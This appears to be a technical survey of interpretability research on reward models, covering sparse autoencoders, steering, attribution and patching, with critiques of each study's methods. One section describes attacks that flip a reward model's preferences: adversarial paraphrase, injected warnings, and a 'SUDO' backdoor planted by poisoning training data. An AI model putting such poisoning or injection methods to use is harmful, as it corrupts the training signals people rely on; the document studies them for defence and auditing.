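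In an appendix, the researchers report a preliminary experiment in which they took one feature that responds to refusals and warnings against harm and multiplied its activation by five. The chosen responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 over 20 safety pairs and 0.02 over 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected response's score didn't change. This is evidence that the feature can affect the score. The small effect on chat is less informative, because the multiplication has no effect where the feature is inactive.

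### Features behind unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), an ICML paper, comes closer to testing whether features cause a reward model's mistakes. It studies pairs that a reward model ranks correctly until someone alters the text in a way that is supposed to leave the better response better. The researchers made three kinds of alteration:

- **Paraphrase.** They used gradients to find the words that most affected the score gap and had GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the preference flipped.
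- **Injection.** They added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **Backdoor.** They put the word "SUDO" in the prompt. This works only on a reward model whose training data someone had poisoned so that the word reverses its preferences.

On HH data, paraphrasing flipped 41 per cent of the correct preferences of a strong eight-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, and injection flipped 36 per cent. The backdoor flipped 92.5 per cent of the poisoned model's. Injection is the most debatable of the three tests of instability, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that calls itself harmful.

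For each of four reward models, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on about 16 million tokens of HH data, and used layer 12 for the main results. They first trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. With the Llama-based model and paraphrased HH data, its accuracy was 94.6 per cent using SAE features and 50.9 per cent, close to chance, using raw activations. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5 per cent, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

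The researchers attribute the advantage to the SAE's sparse features, but it could also come from the order of averaging. They averaged the raw activations over all the tokens in a response, but applied the SAE to each token before averaging. Suppose the activation along a direction is 3 on one token and −3 on another. The raw average is 0, but a feature that keeps only positive values averages 1.5. Averaging first can therefore destroy information that the SAE keeps, and an untrained network with the same nonlinearity might keep some of it too. The paper's other baselines, a linear probe and principal components, don't rule this out because they also apply only linear operations before averaging.

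The interventions are more informative. In feature steering, the researchers chose the 200 features whose activation rose most in altered text and set them close to zero. In residual correction, they left the activations unchanged and added the output of a linear layer, trained on the SAE features, to the score. The table gives the percentage of altered HH pairs that each method put back in the right order in the poisoned model. Without either method, this is zero because the researchers kept only alterations that had flipped the preference.

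| Method | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, one raw direction | 31.6 | 21.9 | 0.8 |
| Steering, 200 random SAE features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Steering, 200 selected SAE features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Correction, raw activations | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |
| Correction, SAE features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

The backdoor result is the best causal evidence from any of these SAEs. Suppressing the selected features almost removed the backdoor, while suppressing random ones had little effect on it, and both left about 96 per cent of unaltered pairs in the right order. For paraphrases, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones. The paraphrasing stopped as soon as the preference flipped, so the scores were probably almost tied, and almost any disturbance would flip some preferences back. For injection, correction from raw activations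 already repaired three-quarters of the pairs, so the SAE added a useful but smaller improvement.

Steering also reduced accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench 2. In a four-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3, suppressing the paraphrase features cut overall accuracy from 83.0 to 59.6. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2 to 37.2, while safety rose slightly from 92.0 to 93.1. The drop may come from the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the suppressed features. The steering formula replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction before suppressing any features, so it also removes whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. This SAE was trained only on HH conversations, which contain plenty of safety material and presumably little mathematics. Suppressing the injection features instead gave nearly the same overall accuracy, 57.9, which also suggests that the reconstruction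 is responsible. Inserting the reconstruction without suppressing any features, or adding the SAE's error back after steering, would test this explanation.

Residual correction avoids this problem and left the Qwen-based model's accuracy at 83.0 after training on paraphrases. But it adds a second reward head trained on examples of the fault, so it shows that layer 12 contains useful information without showing how the original model uses that information.

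### Looking for the reward inside the policy

Earlier work described as reward model interpretation trained autoencoders on the activations of the policy, the language model being tuned, and not on those of a reward model. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained autoencoders on small Pythia language models before and after tuning them with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. In one experiment, a script computed the reward by adding up people's ratings of the words in the text, such as how positive "happy" is. In a second, the reward came from DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier.

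In the model tuned for positive film reviews, 21 of 50 sampled features had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the original model. Marks and colleagues warned that this didn't show that the policy had properly internalised the reward. All the text came from film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily describe a general sentiment feature as one about films.

In the 2024 follow-up paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues replaced the ambiguous term with "learned feedback pattern", which they defined as a change in a language model's activations during tuning that improves its performance on the tuning task. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs in the five layers whose weights had changed most, and used probes on the SAE features to estimate the feedback for each word. For the word-table reward, the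 estimates barely matched the true values, with a Kendall's τ of 0.093 for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and lower values for the other two models.

Simpler probes on models tuned with DPO separated positive from negative examples with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. Another language model had rewritten the example texts to be more or less harmful, so the probes may have needed only to recognise harmful text. Removing features that GPT-4 had linked to the word-table reward lowered the policy's average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not lower it in the third.

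These experiments test how well a policy learned its feedback, so they can't show whether SAEs work on reward models. A reward computed from a word table is already fully known, and DPO has no separate reward model to examine. A policy also needs only enough information to write responses that score well, whereas a reward model has to score bad responses too.

### Methods that use no internals

The commenter's suggestion of reading scored examples now has automated versions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed preference datasets without looking inside a reward model. They trained an SAE on the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in each comparison. These embeddings are vectors that a separate OpenAI model produces to summarise a text's content. The SAE had only 32 features, with about four active at a time, and a language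 model described each one in words.

These few features predicted human choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. In the HH data, a response that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to be chosen, after controlling for length. Movva and colleagues thus found, from the data alone, essentially the same bias that is behind Riggs and Brinkmann's "I don't know" feature.

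They also repaired data, much as *SAFER* did. In comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, people often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Swapping the labels of 1,000 such pairs raised a new reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, with no loss of overall performance. So targeted changes to training data don't require access to a reward model's activations. But a method that uses only the dataset can't show whether a particular reward model learned a bias, ignored it or exaggerated it.

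*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a particular reward model. Its explainer, a language model, reads two scored responses and proposes reasons for the difference in score, such as "uses more polished language". A second language model adds that property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. The explainer then trains on which of its proposals moved the scores as expected. On one Llama-based reward model, 48 per cent of its explanations passed this test in both directions, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o without this training.

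The method used 50 pairs scored by a reward model built on Mistral 7B and found six suspect preferences, including preferences for padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking confidence ranges. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on rejected responses rewritten to show these traits. Its score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, though fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2.

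Slightly more than half of the explanations still failed the two-way test, and Riggs's point about isolating effects may partly explain why. A rewrite that makes an answer more polished may also make it longer, whereas removing an SAE feature leaves the text unchanged. He et al. cite work on SAEs but don't compare their method with it. The only such comparison in the SAE studies is *SAFER*'s GPT-4o-mini baseline, which used a small model's scores with no feedback from the reward model.

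An SAE should be most useful when a fault doesn't appear in ordinary examples. Someone reading scored responses could notice the effect of "SUDO" only if a prompt happened to contain the word. But the features used to suppress that backdoor were chosen by comparing prompts with and without the word, which required already knowing the trigger, whereas an auditor would have to find it first.

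## Language-model features reused inside reward models

Researchers could reuse an SAE from a public collection, such as Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, instead of training and labelling a new one for every reward model. This would work only if reward training leaves the activations close enough to those the SAE was trained on.

### One dictionary on two networks

An appendix to *SteerRM* contains the most direct test. The researchers took SAEs trained on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and ran them on both that model and a Skywork reward model from the same family, using real user queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They compared the reconstruction error and the number of active features in the two models, and measured how much the reward model's score changed when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

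The residual stream SAEs worked well, with error and numbers of active features close to those on the base model and little change in the score. SAEs for the outputs of individual MLPs were less stable, possibly because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so a change in one layer's output may be large relative to that output but small relative to the sum. Skywork's developers started from the instruction-tuned Llama, so the residual stream SAEs worked despite changes from both instruction tuning and reward training.

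These measurements don't quite support *SteerRM*'s conclusion that the base model's features generalise to the reward model. Galichin and colleagues found that base SAEs could reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well even on tokens where half or more of the active features had changed. The number of active features can also stay similar when different features are active. The change in score also needs comparing with the gap between two responses' scores. A shift of 0.2 is tiny if scores range over tens of points, but it could reverse the ranking of two responses separated by 0.1.

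### How far each layer moves

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, using preference labels from a smaller reward model. They then used two standard similarity measures, CKA and CCA, to compare each layer's activations with those of the frozen base model. The changes were concentrated in the middle and final layers.

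Both measures ignore changes that could make a stored SAE fail. CKA, in its usual linear form, ignores a rotation of the whole activation space, and CCA ignores any invertible linear map. A small distance therefore wouldn't guarantee that an old SAE still works. A large CCA distance would mean that a linear map couldn't undo all of the change, so the repair that Chen and colleagues used between language models would be less likely to work.

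Le and colleagues wanted to limit this movement because they suspected that it made reward models generalise badly. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{pair}} \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t\,\in\,y} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{base}}$ are the final-layer states of the two networks at response token $t$, $d$ is their width and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Yang and colleagues' GRM only encourages the token head to keep producing good text, but ANCHOR penalises movement of the states away from the base model's, including rotation. ANCHOR is therefore more promising for a developer who wants to keep using the base model's SAEs.

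The penalty doesn't always lower accuracy. The Llama-based model without ANCHOR predicted 75.7 per cent of held-out choices in HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. With the strongest penalty tested ($\lambda$ = 0.01), which kept activations closest to the base model's, it predicted 76.6 per cent. Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which the model had not trained on, rose from 54.4 to 58.2 per cent. A penalty a hundred times weaker raised accuracy further, to 77.6 per cent on HelpSteer3 and 61.2 per cent on Anthropic's comparisons. But in a Qwen model trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons from 63.5 to 60.6 per cent.

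Le and colleagues also trained linear probes on the finished reward models' activations. On HelpSteer3, these probes reached 75.2 per cent with ANCHOR and 71.1 per cent without it. The researchers trained each probe from scratch, so this is procedure transfer, not tool transfer. They didn't run an SAE on either network.

### SARM

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* makes an SAE part of the reward model. The researchers call the design SARM and build it in four steps:

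1. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They use only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they expect it to reflect the whole sentence.
2. They keep the SAE's encoder, the half that turns an activation into features, and freeze it. They discard the language model's later layers, and the score no longer needs the SAE's decoder.
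3. They add a linear head with one weight per feature, which reads the features at the last token of the response.
4. They train the head and the layers below the SAE on the Skywork comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the version built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Because the head reads only the features, no reconstruction error enters the score, and anyone can list every contribution to it exactly.

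This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's own reward model, which uses all the layers of a Llama of the same size, scored 71.8. To find out what the SAE contributed, the researchers replaced it with an SAE trained on every token, and then with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The preprint and conference versions of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* give identical results:

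| Encoder | Overall | Safety | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on sentence-final tokens | 73.6 | 91.3 | 63.9 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| SAE trained on every token | 71.5 | 92.9 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Random initialisation | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 64.9 |

The results suggest that features learned from a language model help predict preferences, and that the choice of tokens used to train the SAE matters. But nearly half of the 5.2-point advantage over the random encoder comes from Ties, a category of questions with several equally good answers. On mathematics the random encoder did slightly better, and on safety the ordinary SAE did best. The 2.1-point advantage of sentence-final training is small. In a smaller SARM, overall scores ranged from 62.0 to 63.9 when only the dictionary size or the number of active features changed.

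The random baseline is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a linear layer but doesn't specify whether its weights were frozen or whether it kept only the most active features, as the SAE does. Without that selection, a linear layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear head, so the baseline would be an ordinary reward model with half its layers missing. Some of the 5.2 points could then come from selecting a few active features, regardless of what they represent. Comparing the SAE with a frozen random encoder that uses the same selection rule would separate this effect from that of the SAE's learned features.

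The SAE's position in the network made a much larger difference. In the SARM built on a 28-layer, three-billion-parameter Llama, the overall score was 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14. Moving it to layer 21 raised the score only to 64.2, and at layer 28 it was 62.9. The first half of the network is therefore enough to achieve most of this design's performance, at least once its layers have been trained on preferences.

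### Do SARM's features keep their meanings?

Freezing the encoder keeps its weights fixed, but the activations it receives can change because the layers below it are still training. If $e_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $i$, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation $x$ is

$$\nabla_x r = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i e_i.$$

Suppose a feature responds to apologies in the original language model, and apologies are common in rejected responses. The reward head gives the feature a negative weight. Training can then reduce the scores of other bad responses by changing the lower layers so that those responses activate the apology feature more strongly. The feature could end up responding to bad answers in general. The loss doesn't penalize this because it contains no reconstruction term.

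The change from preference training may be modest in practice, because three passes through about 77,000 comparisons in batches of 512 give only about 450 updates, and the learning rate was low. But the researchers did not measure the change. They labelled the features after preference training by giving GPT-4o texts that activated each feature in the finished SARM, so the labels could be accurate for the reward model but wrong for the original language model.

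Some of the labels look doubtful even for the reward model. One positively weighted feature is labelled "Ethical considerations", but its examples include a routine closing line inviting further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". A positive weight on calculations also doesn't show that the model can recognise a correct calculation.

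Changing the head's weight on one safety-related feature raised scores for the chosen responses to safety prompts, with little change elsewhere. This method is useful for adjusting a reward model, but the result isn't evidence that the feature kept its meaning. In a linear head, changing $w_i$ must change the score wherever $z_i$ is positive, so the experiment mainly shows where the feature is active.

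Another concern is the token that SARM reads. A diagram in the conference version shows example texts ending with the marker that closes a chat turn. Ordinary web text doesn't contain this marker, so an SAE trained on web text wouldn't have been trained on it.

To test whether the features' meanings have changed, a researcher could run the same texts through the original Llama layers and SARM's trained layers, apply the frozen encoder to both sets of outputs, and compare the texts on which each feature is active. This test requires no new training.

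### SparseRM

*SparseRM* avoids this problem by freezing the whole backbone. It uses public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope with instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, it uses SAEs trained on the pretrained version, relying on the finding in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that such SAEs also work on instruction-tuned models. It is less certain that this finding holds for individual directions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Gemma's base SAE reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after the SAE was trained further on chat data.

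To select features, the researchers run the language model on chosen and rejected responses and record which features are active at the last token. Of the features active more often on chosen responses, they keep the 128 with the largest difference in frequency, and they do the same for rejected responses. They then take the dot product of the model's activation with each of the 256 feature directions and pass the results to a small neural network, which produces the score. They train only this network, which has about 130,000 weights, while the reward models used for comparison had between 39 and 108 million trained weights.

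Each task needed only about 1,000 labelled training examples. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on two safety datasets and a dataset of truthful and false answers was as follows:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

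A frozen language model can therefore separate good from bad responses on these tasks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports related evidence that responses with more similar deep-layer states in a policy tended to receive more similar scores from a reward model. The 64 per cent that Yang and colleagues' frozen model reached is consistent with these findings, because their comparisons covered general quality, which is harder to judge than safety or truth.

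*SparseRM* is almost as accurate with its 256 selected directions as with the whole activation. Replacing those directions with random ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on SafeRLHF, 2.2 on Red-Teaming and 2.9 on TruthfulQA. The choice of training loss also mattered. *SparseRM* uses a loss that stops increasing the gap between two responses' scores once it reaches a set margin. Using the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 0.4, 1.5 and 2.2 points on the same datasets.

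The last row of the table weakens the claim that the method is interpretable. A feature's label describes the texts on which the SAE activates it, and on most texts its activation is zero. The dot product with the feature's direction is rarely zero and also reflects anything else that overlaps with that direction, so the network receives numbers that the labels may not describe. When the network received the actual feature activations instead, accuracy was about the same as with random directions.

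They found that the selected directions had one advantage over the whole activation. When the reward models were used to filter a policy's responses before DPO training, these directions gave slightly better policies, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They suggest that SAE directions generalise better to text written by the policy. That may be right, but any reduction to 256 numbers might have helped by limiting overfitting, and they didn't repeat the experiment with random directions to check.

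### What a dictionary is trained to preserve

An SAE can't preserve everything, and ordinary training treats an error in one direction as no worse than an equally large error in another. An output layer doesn't treat them equally. Take the earlier example, in which the final state is (2, 3, 3), the reward head is (0.5, −1, 1) and the token difference is (1, 1, −1). The score is 1 and the token difference is 2. Two SAEs might reconstruct the state as follows:

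| Reconstruction | Squared error | Score | Token difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 3.1, 2.9) | 0.18 | 1 | 2.6 |
| (2.3, 2.7, 3) | 0.18 | 1.45 | 2 |

The errors are the same size, but a researcher who judged the SAEs by their effect on token predictions would choose the second one, which gets the score wrong.

Some SAEs are trained with token predictions in mind. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trained SAEs in the ordinary way and then, for the last 25 million tokens, used the loss

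$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat{x}),f(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$, $f$ gives the model's token probabilities, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Karvonen reset $\alpha$ for each batch so that the two terms had equal weight. This short final stage closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in prediction loss between running the model on the original activations and running it on the reconstructions. Results on other tests were mixed. For some SAEs, individual features became better at identifying known concepts, but removing features became less effective at correcting a biased classifier.

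Such an SAE may suit a reward model less well, because the extra term prioritizes information that affects token predictions. The obvious change is to replace that term with the error in the score difference between two responses. But a more accurate score wouldn't necessarily mean better features. Karvonen found that a rank-two correction captured more than half of the benefit for token predictions. Because a score is a single number, a correction along $w_r$ alone could repair it at the last layer and leave every feature as hard to interpret as before.

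Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a different case, in which the researcher trains a new linear probe on the reconstructions. Let $X$ hold the activations for $n$ texts, one per row. For a property with values $y$, the predictions of the best probe, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, are

$$p = G\,(G+n\lambda I)^{-1}\,y, \qquad G = XX^\top.$$

If $\hat{p}$ holds the predictions of the best probe on the reconstructions, then $\lVert p-\hat{p}\rVert^2$ measures how much the SAE changed what a probe can predict about that property. Deshpande proved that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and number of active features, yet each can be better than the other for a different property.

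A simplified version of the problem, which limits the number of directions the reconstruction can use, shows why low-variance properties are at risk of being lost. Dropping a direction with total squared variation $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the ordinary error, but only $(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n\lambda))^2$ to the average change in probe predictions. If $n\lambda$ is 1, dropping directions with total squared variation 100 and 4 adds 100 and 4 to the ordinary error, but 0.98 and 0.64 to the change in predictions. Ordinary training therefore penalizes the loss of the weaker direction much less, even though a probe can use it nearly as well. If preference information varies little in general web text, an SAE trained on that text could easily lose it.

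Deshpande added the change in probe predictions to the training loss for SAEs on GPT-2 Small. This reduced the change by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent without increasing reconstruction error, but the ordinary SAE was clearly better for about 9 or 10 per cent of randomly chosen targets. GPT-2 was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing sentences with the right name when it used the new SAE's reconstructions.

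SARM's new head resembles a newly trained probe, whereas *SteerRM* puts SAE reconstructions into a reward model whose later layers and head are already fixed. An SAE could work well for one and poorly for the other. In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande also specified which family of properties the SAE should protect, and the change in predictions for that family fell by 25 per cent. Preference labels could serve as the protected property, but neither Deshpande nor Karvonen tested a reward model.

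### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a shared dictionary for a reward model and its base model. The crosscoder in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* shows how to build one. Adapted to this case, feature $j$ would have the activation

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{B}\cdot h^{B} + e_j^{R}\cdot h^{R} + b_j\big),$$

where $h^B$ and $h^R$ are the two networks' activations on the same text, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder multiplies $f_j$ by one direction, $d_j^B$, to reconstruct the base model's activation and by another, $d_j^R$, to reconstruct the reward model's. The angle between the directions would show how far a feature had rotated, and their lengths would show whether it was new, if the researcher avoided the artefacts of the usual sparsity penalty.

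At the last layer, $w_r^\top d_j^R$ would also give each feature's direct effect on the score, ignoring the final norm. A researcher could then add up how much of the score gap between two responses comes from features that the base model already had. This would directly test Riggs and Brinkmann's claim that most of a reward model's features come from pretraining.

There also seems to be no published case of a base model describing its reward model's activations in words. A researcher could use an oracle like those in *Activation Oracles* to ask the same question about both models' activations on one response, such as whether the response is a refusal. Different answers would suggest where to look for a change, though the oracle might be less reliable on the reward model's activations.

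A less compute-intensive experiment would apply an existing SAE to three networks: a pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version and a reward model trained from that version. *SteerRM* compared only the pretrained model and the reward model, so its results combine the effects of instruction tuning and reward training. The inputs should be prompts with chosen and rejected responses, and the measurements should include the token from which the reward model takes its score. The researcher would check whether each feature is active on the same texts in all three networks, and could repeat this with reward models trained with LoRA, with full fine-tuning and with a frozen backbone. Feature activations in the frozen backbone should match those in the instruction-tuned model exactly, so a mismatch would suggest a mistake in the code.

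## Attribution and intervention experiments inside reward models

Researchers have looked for the parts of a reward model that produce its score by splitting the score among components, switching off neurons and deleting directions from activations. A shared dictionary wouldn't identify these parts, even if it matched every feature of the reward model to one in its base model.

Nadaf tested two reward models, each built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers. Skywork-Reward has an ordinary reward head. ArmoRM has 19 outputs for different objectives and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. To get a single direction for ArmoRM, Nadaf averaged the weight vectors of the 19 outputs and ignored the prompt-dependent weighting. Both models scored about 695 pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

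### Where the preference appears

Nadaf used the reward version of the logit lens to find the depth at which the gap between the two responses first reaches half its final value. The table gives this depth as a fraction of the network, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Type of pair | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
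| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the preference typically appears around layer 29 of 32. Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its multiple objectives, but the measurement could also be responsible. It uses an averaged vector, which isn't the one ArmoRM applies to any particular prompt. It also records the first layer where the gap reaches half its final value, so an early fluctuation can reach that threshold if the final gap is small. ArmoRM's correctness pairs have the smallest final gap and also the earliest and most variable depth.

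The lens detects only what already lies along $w_r$, so earlier layers may contain the information even when the lens finds it at a late depth. The smaller SARM, for example, did almost as well when its head read from halfway through the network as from the last layer.

On helpfulness, safety and correctness, attribution also ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork, any two types of pair shared at least nine of their ten most important components, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf suggests that Skywork uses a single mechanism for all preferences. But the same pattern would appear if Skywork's last MLPs wrote large vectors regardless of the text. Running attribution on the instruction-tuned Llama, with the difference between two tokens' logits in place of the score, would show whether the pattern depends on reward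 training.

### Concept directions

Nadaf also built a direction for each of six concepts, such as formality, by averaging the difference in activations between texts with and without that concept. Nadaf then measured each direction's cosine similarity with $w_r$, added the direction to the residual stream in varying amounts, and recorded how the score changed. The table shows Nadaf's results for Skywork, with an added last column that divides the change in score by the cosine similarity.

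| Concept | Cosine with $w_r$ | Change in score per unit added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

All six cosines are far above the roughly 1/64 expected by chance. The score also rose linearly as Nadaf added more of a direction, which Nadaf calls a strong signal that the concept is locally represented as a linear direction.

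The near-constant ratio may only reflect where the direction was added. By default, Nadaf's library adds it at the last layer, after which only the final norm and the reward head remain. Ignoring the norm, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score by $\alpha\,w_r^\top v$ for any vector $v$, so the score would change linearly with $\alpha$ even if the direction were meaningless. The second measurement therefore mostly repeats the first. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a better test, because its effect on the score would then depend on the later layers.

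The confidence and hedging directions both raise the score, which is odd because the two traits are near opposites. The directions may share something their labels don't capture, such as longer or better-written text. In a separate test with two pairs of responses per trait, Skywork gave lower scores to confident and sycophantic answers, even though the confidence and agreement directions raise its score. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement on substance and penalises flattery, but two pairs per trait are too few to establish that.

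### Why attribution and patching can disagree

Nadaf's main result is that attribution doesn't predict the effects of activation patching. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model has three components. A writes 2 along $w_r$. B reads A's output and writes −1.5 along $w_r$. C writes 0 along $w_r$, but A needs C's output to work. The score is the sum, 0.5.

| Component | Attribution | Change in score if removed |
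|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing A eliminates its 2 and also B's −1.5, because B has no input without A, so the score falls from 0.5 to 0. Removing C stops A and therefore B, so the score again falls to 0. Attribution makes A look most important and C look irrelevant, yet removing either one lowers the score by 0.5. If we ignore the signs, the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly 0.

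Both columns are correct. Attribution measures what each component adds in the intact network, while the effect of removing a component also includes the resulting changes in all the others.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how later layers of a language model compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some of this compensation to the final layer norm. If removing an attention head makes the residual stream smaller, the norm divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. On average, this rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. Llama-based reward models have a similar final norm, so they should show some of the same compensation.

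### Checking the patching result

For this comparison, Nadaf used only the first helpfulness, correctness and safety pair for each model. In the run on the preferred response, Nadaf replaced the output of each of the 64 attention and MLP components, one at a time, with that component's output from the rejected response. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

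| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf acknowledges that one pair per category is a small sample, but considers the conclusion robust because attribution failed to predict the effects of patching in all six cases. That argument doesn't work if the patches in all six cases have the same fault, and they probably do.

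On Skywork's helpfulness pair, patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31, although the average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. Replacing every activation with those from the rejected response would give the rejected response's score, so the change would equal the gap. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, a single patch that changes the score by 30 has put the network in a state that neither response would produce. The correctness pair has the same problem, since its largest effect was 15.75 and the average gap for correctness pairs was 4.5.

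The likely cause is that Nadaf's library copies activations position by position. Both runs have the same prompt, so patching the prompt changes nothing. But the responses usually have different tokens at the same position. The fiftieth token might be "because" in one and "the" in the other. After the patch, the residual stream there combines the embedding of "because" with the first MLP's output for "the". This mismatch occurs at nearly every position in the response and affects every later layer. A large change in the score may therefore show only that the network handles scrambled text badly.

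When the rejected response is shorter, the patches also miss the last token, so they don't show the last MLP's effect. Because attribution is largest in the late layers, exaggerated patching effects in early layers and missing effects in late ones would together produce a negative correlation between the two methods' results. Even with aligned responses, the methods would measure different things, since attribution covers only the last token and the patches cover every token.

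Nadaf's library includes a check for unnatural activations, but the paper reports no results from it. The default threshold also looks too low. The check flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction, exceeds 2. For roughly normally distributed data with 4,096 dimensions, a typical distance is about 64, so the formula as written would flag almost every activation.

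Nadaf also claims that the disagreement is larger in reward models than in language models, perhaps because a single output makes it easier for other components to compensate. The experiments didn't include a language model as a control, so they don't support this comparison.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) offers a rough reference point from language models. For each of nine tasks, it used a "routing score" to select ten of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then checked whether they were among the 100 heads with the largest intervention effects. Depending on the checkpoint and intervention, 31 to 46 of the 90 selections were in the top 100, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The patching experiments used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. Because a routing score isn't the same as attribution, these results don't show whether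 attribution and intervention disagree more in language models or in reward models.

A better test would use response pairs of equal length that differ in one word, such as a right and a wrong answer to a factual question. Researchers could patch the last token alone and then all tokens, in both the reward model and its base model. At Nadaf's speed of 30 minutes a pair, 100 pairs would take about 50 hours for each model and type of patch.

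### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

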